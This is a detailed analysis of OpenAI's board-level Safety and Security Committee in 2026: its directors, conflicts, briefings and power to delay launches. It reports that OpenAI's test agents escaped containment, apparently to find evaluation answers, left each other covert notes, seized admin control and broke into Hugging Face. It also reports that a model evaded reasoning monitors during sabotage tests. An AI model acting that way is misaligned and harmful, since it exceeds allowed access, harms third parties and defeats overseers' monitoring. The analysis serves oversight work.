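In the same interview, Christiano argued that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he reasoned, a rival could steal the methods of a developer that slows down for safety and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his estimate that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people share his view, and he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

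It is unusual for a director to call publicly for his own company to stop part of its core work. The remarks also concern the committee's remit, which includes security. He told Patel that AI developers' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Outsiders benefit from hearing this, but managers may be less candid with a member who gives interviews, and the public may mistake his opinions for the committee's findings. A new committee should agree in advance on what its members must keep confidential, and let them speak for themselves on general questions.

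Wilkins thought that Christiano's seat on the board undermined his warnings, and asked why someone who believed them would not be working to shut the technology down. Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". If he had declined, the seat might have gone to someone less worried. A stronger objection than Wilkins's is that Christiano's name lends the company credibility even if the other members outvote him. He seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that his joining was not an endorsement and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is also a sensible way to judge his appointment, which shows that the Foundation was willing to seat a critic, but not how much influence he has.

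If the committee decides by majority vote, Christiano and Kolter together need one more member to stop a launch.

#### His government post

When he joined, Christiano was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests frontier models. He could therefore have helped the government evaluate a model while overseeing the company that built it. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself as a "Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

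As worded, the footnote restricts his government work, not his work for OpenAI. A limit on his OpenAI work would make him nearly useless to the committee. The restriction also covers evaluations of other companies' models, which makes sense because those could give an OpenAI director confidential information about its rivals. It is less clear whether "OpenAI-related matters" include a testing standard that would apply to every developer.

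The problem may no longer exist, since Patel and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* both described Christiano's government work as past, though neither reported that he had left CAISI. The announcement also does not mention whether he kept any OpenAI shares from his time as an employee. Any developer that appoints a former employee to a safety committee should establish whether that person still holds shares in the company and publish the answer.

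### Directors who sit on both boards

A dual director sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter were dual directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, bringing it to eleven directors.

| Body | Members | Dual directors | Share |
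|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation board, October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Foundation board, July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Foundation board, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| SSC before Christiano | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| SSC with Christiano | 5 | 3 | 60% |

In these figures, Christiano is a Foundation-only director. Axios reported that he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's version is more reliable because the Foundation appoints the company's directors.

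OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. Another argument for it is that dual directors know the company's plans, finances and promises to customers, so they can recognize when managers exaggerate how much a delay would hurt the company. If the committee halts a launch, a dual director can also explain the decision to the company's board the same day and vote there to enforce it. A committee of outsiders would have to persuade a second group of directors who had not seen the evidence.

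Dual directors may also have approved plans that a delay would upset, such as a March budget that depends on a June launch, which would make it awkward for them to vote for the delay. On safety and security, their duty is to the mission on both boards. The restructuring agreements also require the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to train them each year on what they owe to each board. But training and a legal duty can't do much about directors' loyalty to their colleagues and to a plan they helped make.

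The overlap matters even more on the full board, because nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would vote on replacing the company's directors are themselves company directors. In a dispute over whether to overrule the committee, its five members wouldn't have a majority of the Foundation's board even if they all agreed.

Observer seats provide some of the benefits of dual directors without this conflict. Kolter and Christiano can follow the company board's discussions but have no vote there, so they never have to approve a commercial plan. They also lack the power to act on that board, but one or two dual directors on the committee would be enough to supply it, and a majority is harder to justify.

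#### The second Foundation-only director

The restructuring agreements partly addressed this problem. Under the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice listed, the Foundation had until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, including the committee's chair. In early September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had yet to name a second such director and that the two people it appointed in July had joined both boards.

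Christiano's appointment appears to have met the requirement about seven weeks early. He sits only on the Foundation's board, and the terms do not require the second director to have any particular history there. When the Foundation announced his appointment, it linked it broadly to the agreements but did not say that he filled this seat.

OpenAI's page on its structure had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing dual director would leave the company's board. Instead, OpenAI added a newcomer, and the number of dual directors stayed at nine. If a dual director had stepped down as well, eight of the eleven would sit on both boards. The Foundation also has only as many Foundation-only directors as it needs. If Kolter or Christiano leaves, it will have just one until it finds a replacement or moves a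 dual director off the company's board.

### Customers on the board

Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both banks use OpenAI's products. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointments to OpenAI's possible stock market debut. Bankers are an obvious choice for a company that wants to sell shares, but because these two joined both boards, they also gained votes on the body that oversees safety.

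Not For Private Gain objected that both banks are such significant customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and that these relationships may create conflicts of interest. It said six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They were Vélez, Vince, Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

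OpenAI's page, written before the two bankers joined, describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent. This is correct if business ties don't count, and Not For Private Gain accepts that, by that definition, OpenAI meets the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The restructuring agreements let the company's board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. Calling the directors independent therefore doesn't answer the criticism.

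How much a customer tie matters depends on the business. A bank that wants the newest model has a reason to dislike delays, and its chief executive may want to stay on good terms with a supplier. But a dangerous model could also enable cyberattacks on the bank, so Vince and Vélez, neither of whom sits on the SSC, have a commercial reason to want strong safeguards too.

D'Angelo's interests are less balanced. Quora's Poe service gives users access to AI models, so a delayed OpenAI release can also delay a Quora product. In his favor, he was one of the four directors who briefly removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which is better evidence of independence than most directors can offer. A new committee shouldn't need members with such a record, and it can't count on finding them.

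Kolter is not among the six people in Not For Private Gain, but his role at Gray Swan deserves the same scrutiny. An AI security startup could well want frontier developers as customers. If OpenAI were one, Kolter would be overseeing a client of a company he advises.

A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who know the most about AI. A safety committee can instead use a narrower test than the usual one for independence, by asking whether a member or the member's employer would gain or lose money if a particular launch moved by three months. Members should disclose any interest that might meet this test, and recuse themselves from the vote if it does. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it works this way. Recusals also matter when choosing the committee's size, because one recusal from a five-member committee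 leaves four voters, who could tie and be unable to delay a launch.

### Time

All five members of OpenAI's committee serve part-time. D'Angelo runs a company, Christiano runs a research organization, and Kolter was heading a university department and advising two companies when he joined. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Not For Private Gain questioned whether part-time directors could adequately oversee the company's safety decisions.

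If a committee reviews 15 releases a year and each takes three days of reading and meetings, every member needs 45 days a year, or almost a day a week. Overseeing training runs, incidents and changes to the company's safety policies takes more time. Reviews also come at short notice, often in the week before a launch, when a member with another full-time job may be traveling or dealing with a crisis elsewhere.

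Full-time members would solve this, but they would depend on the committee for their income, and after a few years they might come to think like managers. Someone with a university post or an established career can resign in protest without worrying about money.

A reasonable compromise is to make the chair's job close to full-time, with a fixed term and pay that managers cannot change, and to ask the other members for a set number of days. Their letters of appointment should state that number, limit their other board seats, and require them to be available at two days' notice, terms that few sitting chief executives could meet.

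## Briefing the committee

Even an expert director with plenty of time can't judge a release if the briefing leaves out a test that went badly. A new committee should therefore put in writing what it must receive before a launch, who sends it, and how far in advance.

### What members need before a launch

| Item | What it should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores against thresholds that the company chose beforehand, including failed, unclear and abandoned tests | Members see only the tests that favor release. |
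| Unresolved objections | The views of staff who disagree with the recommendation, in their own words | Members mistake a compromise for agreement. |
| Safeguard tests | Who attacked the safeguards, for how long, with what success, and which attacks they left out | "No bypass found" may mean that nobody tried very hard. |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near misses since the last review, including those in training and internal testing | Members hear of a pattern only after it causes harm. |
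| Outside evaluations | The evaluators' full reports and the limits on what they could examine | Members read a manager's summary of a critic's findings. |
| Time | Enough working days to read, ask questions and get answers | The launch date settles the matter. |

Members also need to receive the results together, because one finding can change the meaning of another. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient for release. It described monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions as a second layer of defense, in case the model did something its users had not authorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, disclosed that this layer had become less dependable, because Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal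 monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. That may well be an adequate answer, but a director who had seen only the September 1 account would have overestimated the second layer and not known to ask how much protection remained if the first one failed.

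OpenAI revised the card six days after the launch to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Committee members need such caveats before they decide. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's committee, the SSC, had them in time.

Outside evaluations need some scrutiny too. One set of Astra's tests measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. It came from a collaboration with Gray Swan, where SSC chair Zico Kolter held a post in 2024. If he still has an interest in the company, another member should lead the questions about those results.

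### What OpenAI's committee receives

In September 2024, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, as well as reports on monitoring after release, and would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. For o1, which OpenAI released that month, the committee reviewed both the criteria for judging whether the model was fit to launch and the test results. Seeing the criteria lets members tell if managers loosen them from one launch to the next.

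Kolter also has an observer seat on the company's board, which lets him see the information it receives about safety decisions, according to the Associated Press interview in SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* The same managers prepare much of that material, so it is not an independent check on them, but he can notice if they describe a model's risks differently to the safety committee and to the directors who are waiting for its revenue.

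In the interview, Kolter said he expected the committee to consider whether an AI agent could leak data after reading malicious text, how well the company protects model weights, whether models help people build biological weapons, and how chatbots affect users' mental health. He would not discuss particular releases because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Kolter was more forthcoming under oath in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted, he testified that besides making two formal requests for delay, the committee had on many occasions "asked for more data prior to final review", and that this had delayed models. His answer is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to presentations. It also suggests that the committee can delay a launch informally by requesting data,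 since managers apparently waited for it to finish its review. The quoted passage does not identify the models, the missing data or the length of the delays.

OpenAI's description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the briefings. It does not specify how many days members have to read them, or whether members see full results or summaries. It is also unclear who picks the "representatives" of the safety teams, and whether members can talk to them without a manager present.

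### When the briefing comes from the people who want to launch

Ordinary summarizing can mislead a board even when nobody lies. Suppose a tester writes that she got past a model's safeguards twice in 50 attempts and ran out of time before trying the most promising method. Her team leader reports two bypasses, both with fixes on the way. The executive who briefs the committee has one slide for the whole subject, and writes that testing found minor issues that engineers are resolving. The committee never learns that the most promising method went untried, which was the most important fact in the tester's note.

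The people who shorten the report also have reasons to prefer the shorter version. They may have promised customers a launch date, and their bonuses or reputations may depend on meeting it. The tester could object to the cuts, but her team leader decides whether she is promoted.

**Direct access to safety staff** means fewer people relay information to the committee. Audit committees commonly meet a company's auditors without managers present, and a safety committee can do the same with the people who ran the tests. It should choose whom to meet, including junior staff, and hold the meetings before every major review. If it meets them only when something seems wrong, an invitation marks the employee as a suspected dissenter. The committee could usefully ask each of them what they would test if they had another month.

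**Its own advisers** help the committee interpret what it hears, especially on subjects no member knows well. The committee has to choose and pay them itself, because an adviser who hopes for more work from the company's managers has a reason to agree with them. Each adviser is another person who could leak or lose dangerous information, so a small standing group is better than new consultants for every launch.

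**A right to demand data** is the one remedy OpenAI's published rules clearly provide, and Kolter's testimony suggests the committee uses it. But members have to know what to ask for, and the answer comes from the people they are checking. Standing access to the test results and the incident log would be stronger, because members could find things nobody thought to mention.

### The Hugging Face incident

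The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolated test environment, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other notes on an internal software service.

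The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
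| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks the service offline. Responders find that someone or something has gained administrator-level control of it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations after blocking the known weaknesses. |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access by another route. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
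| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting by staff and the public announcement. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agreed, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

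#### What a briefing would have contained

The entries for June 27 and July 5 matter most for a board committee because they show that information the company had did not reach the people making the decision. On June 27, responders worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

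If the SSC had asked those leaders for a briefing on July 6, they could have honestly said that the company had found a security compromise, closed the holes and was ready to resume testing. The members would have had no reason to suspect that agents were cooperating across separate tests. A rule requiring managers to brief the committee fully and truthfully would not have helped, because these managers did not know about the cooperation.

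Access to the incident log or to the responders might have helped the committee. A member reading the June 27 entry could have asked why agents in separate tests were communicating at all, and whether anyone had seen it before. Those questions might have revealed the May sighting before testing resumed. I don't think this was very likely, since the specialists who first saw the activity also missed its importance. But a director is in a better position to ask than someone trying to get a broken service running again.

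The incident also shows how a true statement can give false reassurance. Before July, OpenAI used software to monitor models' reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. A manager could have presented that to the committee as good coverage, but the software was not running on the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When managers report on monitoring coverage, members should ask them to list the activities that are not monitored.

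A more basic problem is that the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 did not clearly require anyone to tell the committee about an accident during internal testing. The model behind most of the activity was not heading for release, so no launch briefing was due. It had no users, so there was no post-release monitoring to report. The regular technical assessments or conversations with the security team might have covered the accident.

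#### The committee's part in the response

More is publicly known about the committee's role after the breach than before it. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC, and that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. Three days later, a spokesperson repeated in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the review. On July 28, the company said it would go through the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

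The technical report gives few details of that oversight. In a closing passage, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and described the two bodies' general duties. The passage attributes no question, finding or decision to the committee. "Oversight" could mean that the members directed parts of the inquiry, or that they received a presentation at the end.

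No public record shows whether anyone told the committee about the May sighting, the June alert or the July 5 compromise at the time, or consulted it before testing resumed. Not For Private Gain pointed out this gap in September and asked OpenAI how it had kept the committee informed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee was told or consulted.

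The outside review could not fill that gap either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Testing resumed on July 7, so the review excluded the decision to resume and every earlier warning. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. A board committee has good reason to commission that part of an inquiry itself, because managers would otherwise oversee an inquiry into their own conduct.

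OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

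These changes should get warnings to managers faster. The technical report sets out four parts of the new escalation protocol, and none of them mentions the SSC. A new committee can close that gap by requiring the head of the response to tell the chair directly whenever a model gets past its containment, within 24 hours and before anyone restarts the work. OpenAI opened its incident on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, so there would have been time to tell the chair first.

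### Staff and resources

Reading incident logs and interviewing testers takes more hours than five part-time directors have. At the May 2026 trial, Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. That is about 40 for each current committee member, and all of them are among the staff the committee oversees.

The committee has no publicly known staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found that the OpenAI Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but found no public evidence of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive as of September. Almost a year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could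 hire staff.

At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considered this hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's duties under the restructuring agreements.

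Taylor had a point, since the question was about research and the Foundation doesn't need a laboratory. But someone has to check whether the company ensures safety, and the agreements give that job to a committee of the Foundation. If the committee's chair thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, he is less likely to press for a staff of analysts.

The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the personnel and support it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this term because so little support was visible. The rating is a suspicion based on missing information, and the committee may have help that nobody has announced.

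An employee whom the company lends to the committee for a year at no charge knows the systems and the people, but will want a good job to go back to. The committee should also hire at least a few of its own staff, whom managers can't reassign.

The Foundation can afford to hire analysts for the committee. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Ten analysts at $2 million each, which allows for the high salaries in AI, would cost $20 million a year, or at most 2% of the planned spending. They could sit in on the safety teams' meetings, follow up incidents and write the committee members a short independent assessment of each release.

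#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Without its own analysts, a committee depends heavily on how the company organizes its safety work. OpenAI reorganized this work at the end of July, in the middle of the Hugging Face response. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks, with separate people in charge of biological risks and cybersecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

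On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson denied a Financial Times story, telling TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn the story when TNW published the denial.

The two accounts differ less than they first seem to. TNW noted that nobody disputed the division of the work among subject leaders. The disagreement is over whether people with those jobs still make up a team. TNW raised the concern that no single team now had a complete view, but it also gave the argument that risk specialists who work beside the engineers may get their warnings heard sooner under the new arrangement.

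Under the new arrangement, Jain is the natural person to brief the SSC on all severe risks. That is convenient, but everything the members hear could then pass through one manager. They would do better to meet the three subject leaders separately as well, and to ask each which risks fall between their areas. For example, an attack in which a model uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training could belong to two areas or to none. A company that reorganizes its safety teams should also tell the committee beforehand who will write each part of the evidence.

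### How long the reading takes

Astra's launch gives a rough idea of how much time a committee needs. OpenAI announced its conclusion about the safeguards on a Tuesday and released the model with its system card that Thursday. By the end of September, the card was about 41,000 words long, but the launch version was shorter because it didn't include the appendices on later products.

At 100 words a minute, which is slow enough to study the tables, the card's 41,000 words take almost seven hours to read. If the launch version was a quarter shorter, it would still have taken more than five. A director who received it on Tuesday evening could have spent all of Wednesday reading and had no time left to ask a question or check the answer with an outside expert. Some evidence was also still arriving. On September 1, OpenAI said a new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards was under way, and in the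 card it reported that the round was done.

The SSC may have had much longer than this. OpenAI had suspected since early August that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, so managers could have been sending the committee's members drafts for weeks. OpenAI could also have reached its conclusion some time before announcing it. The public dates show only how little time a committee would have if it waited for the finished documents.

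Members can avoid that by reading results as they come in, and then having a fixed period with the complete file before they vote. Ten working days would be reasonable for a model at a new risk level:

- three days to read
- one day to agree on questions and send them
- three days for the company to answer
- one day for private meetings with safety staff and advisers
- one day to meet and decide
- one day in reserve

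If managers change the model or its safeguards during the ten days, or a late test turns up something new, they should send the members a list of the differences, and the members should get extra time to review the affected parts. Minor updates need much less time. The chair can shorten the period for an urgent release, such as a fix for a dangerous flaw, but should record the reason.

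## Using the power to delay a launch

A committee should agree on a procedure for delays before its first dispute. After reading the file and questioning the testers, the members may decide that a model isn't ready. A vote to "wait until it's safe" won't help much, because the engineers won't have a clear target and people may argue later about whether the model is safe enough.

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's committee, the SSC, uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested two delays, but nobody has disclosed which models it delayed. OpenAI also held back models and training runs in the summer and fall of 2026, but management seems to have made those decisions.

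### The steps of a delay

In the earlier example, an outside tester bypassed a model's biological-weapons safeguards a few days before a Monday launch. The committee's order to delay the launch could fit on one page.

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Concern | An outside tester got past the safeguards in an afternoon, with a method that the company's own testers had not tried. |
| What is on hold | Release to anyone outside the company, and staff use of the version without safeguards, except for testing |
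| Condition for release | The same tester and a second team, working 40 hours each, fail to get a usable answer to any of 30 agreed questions. |
| Review date | Three weeks from today. The hold continues until the committee votes to end it. |
| Vote and reasons | Four to none, with the chief executive's written objection attached |

The committee has to state its concern precisely enough for engineers to reproduce the problem. Its delay order should also cover use inside the company, because staff can still use a model before it is released.

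The condition is the hardest part to write. In the example, two teams must look for new ways around the safeguards, with 80 hours between them, about twenty times as long as the first bypass took. "Improve the safeguards" would be too vague, since almost any patch would satisfy it, and "block the tester's method" would be too narrow, because engineers could do that and leave similar methods open.

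Even a strict condition, such as requiring that 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, can be met when the true success rate is about 1%. (When all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*.) A popular model may face far more than 300 attempts, from attackers who learn from each failure. Before they see the new results, the members should decide how much testing is enough.

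The committee meets again on the review date, but the model doesn't automatically launch then. If the engineers finish early, the committee can meet early, and if they need more time, it sets another date. Members can also change the condition at a review if they find it was too lenient or impossible to meet. They should write down why, because conditions tend to loosen as a delay gets more expensive.

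The committee should record its vote, its reasons and any dissent. The record will help members when a similar problem turns up in the next model, and it will let a regulator check later what they knew. When the committee reviews the delay, it can release the model, extend the delay or allow a narrower release. Management can also abandon the model.

### How much to hold back

| Choice | Advantage | Cost |
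|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole release | Nobody outside the company can misuse the model. | Everyone loses the harmless uses too. |
| Hold back some features | Most users get the model on time. | The restriction is only as strong as the safeguards that enforce it. |
| Release to a few users first | The company learns from real use while it can still change course. | Someone can steal an account, and the chosen customers gain an advantage over their rivals. |
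| Delay for a fixed period | Engineers and customers can plan. | Pressure to release builds as the end date approaches, even if the problem remains. |
| Delay until a condition is met | The evidence decides when the delay ends. | The delay can drag on unless someone has to review it. |

OpenAI combined several of these when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days". The most powerful cybersecurity abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

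The argument for holding back only those abilities is that they help defenders as well as attackers. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help maintainers fix them, so a complete hold also delays the repairs. Giving selected defenders the abilities first preserves some of that benefit.

But most users were getting the same underlying model, so safeguards had to keep them from using its dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software that screens for misuse should catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse. A committee that approves a partial release needs to know what share of requests gets past all the safeguards combined, since an attacker would have to get past every one.

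OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user may have to review a flagged action before the task continues, but the task stops for developers who use the model through their own software. Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin put the overhead of the monitoring OpenAI described in August at about 20%. If management proposes extra monitoring as an alternative to delay, the committee should check that the company has budgeted for it, because managers may otherwise be tempted to cut it back after launch.

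### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the SSC has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On May 12, 2026, he testified in federal court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quoted this from the official transcript, and Lopatto and Field reported the same number in their live coverage of the trial. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

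Kolter was under oath, and he was describing the committee's own conduct, so there is little reason to doubt the number. But the public accounts of his testimony leave out almost everything else that someone judging the committee would want to know:

- which models the committee delayed, and when
- what was wrong with them
- how long the delays lasted
- what the committee asked for, and whether it got it
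- whether managers had wanted to launch on the original date

How managers respond to a delay matters most, because a committee shows its strength when it stops a launch that managers want. "No pushback" could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority even when a delay hurt, that they already had doubts about the launch, or that the delays were too short to be worth opposing.

Kolter also described the committee as making requests, which is weaker than its power under the restructuring agreements to "require" safety measures, including a halt. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with that term based on his testimony. That seems a little generous, because two requests that met no resistance are good evidence that managers listen to the committee, but not that they would obey an order they disagreed with.

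#### What he declined to say in 2025

In an Associated Press interview in November 2025, six months before the trial, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Because the committee has a confidentiality rule, Kolter's silence in that interview is not evidence of whether it had delayed anything by then. Either of the delays described in the testimony could have come before the interview, in which case he was keeping a confidence, or both could have come after it.

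The testimony also weakens the case for such a broad rule. Kolter gave the number of formal requests in open court without identifying a model or revealing anything that could help an attacker. A committee could publish its own count every year, with the length of each delay and a general reason, such as "weak safeguards against biological misuse". It could still keep the details private until engineers have fixed the problem.

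#### Delays caused by questions

Kolter said the committee's requests for data had delayed models "many other times", so they may have affected launch dates more than its two formal requests did. When managers postpone a launch because the committee is still waiting for an answer, the postponement counts as a management hold rather than a formal delay, because the managers made the decision.

A part-time committee can ask for data without holding a vote or accusing anyone of carelessness, and managers can't easily object. But a request for data sets no condition for release and no review date, and managers can decide for themselves that their answer is good enough. The committee may later have only an email to show that it did its job.

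Whenever a request for information delays a launch, the committee's secretary should record the question, the answer and the length of the delay in days. If the answer doesn't satisfy the members, they can vote on a formal delay.

### What share of launches the committee delayed

Two delays would be more significant the fewer models OpenAI released in the period. Between September 2024, when the committee received its power to delay, and February 2026, OpenAI published separate system cards, which report a model's safety tests, for at least twelve models and products: o1, Sora, Operator, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 (together with o4-mini), ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, Sora 2, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex.

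| Releases counted | Number | Share formally delayed, if each request concerned a different release |
|---|---|---|
| Separate system cards listed above | 12 | 17% |
| The same, plus open-weight models and updates with an addendum to an earlier card | About 20 | About 10% |

Both figures would be lower if there were more cards from the spring of 2026, or if the two requests concerned the same model. The delayed models might not all be on the list, since OpenAI may have dropped one or released it without a card. A reasonable summary is that the committee formally delayed about one major release in ten.

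The share of releases that a committee formally delays is hard to interpret. If a committee formally delays two of a company's 20 releases, that result could have come about in at least three different ways.

| | Releases with a serious problem | Fixed before the committee voted | Formally delayed | Launched with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Problems settled early | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
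| Weak committee | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The first company's committee has little to do, and the second's works mostly by asking questions and giving advance warnings. The third company's committee is failing, but all three have the same record of formal delays.

Kolter's remark about requests for data points toward the second history, because it describes managers supplying missing evidence before a final review, but it doesn't rule out the third. A committee can ask many questions and still miss the important ones, and a delay caused by missing data may show only that managers sent an incomplete file.

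An outsider could tell the histories apart only by looking at what happened after launch. If a serious problem appears, someone should check whether the committee's file contained signs of it. A few such cases would be more informative than the share of launches delayed. Setting a target for that share would do harm, because a committee that had to delay one launch in five to appear strict would delay safe models.

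### The postponements of 2026

OpenAI's best-known postponements all came after Kolter testified, so none of them can be among the two he described.

| What OpenAI held back | When | Who reportedly decided | Stated role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks in the summer, longer for the largest runs | OpenAI, with no person named | Oversight of the incident review, but no stated role in the pause |
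| Part of GPT-6 Astra's development and its release | Announced August 7; launched September 3 | OpenAI, with no person named | None stated in OpenAI's two main launch posts |
| Training of its latest models | Reported September 27 | OpenAI | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed September 28 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | None known |

Management appears to have decided all four delays. The committee may have been involved in some of them, but no one has publicly said that it decided any.

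#### The summer training pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and tighten its alignment requirements. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security standards for them. On August 28 it restarted the large run it had paused. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

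Throughout its account of the pause in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we" paused and "we" restarted, without identifying who made either decision. The SSC was overseeing the review of the incident, so it may well have discussed the pause, but that would not mean it ordered the pause or had to agree before training resumed.

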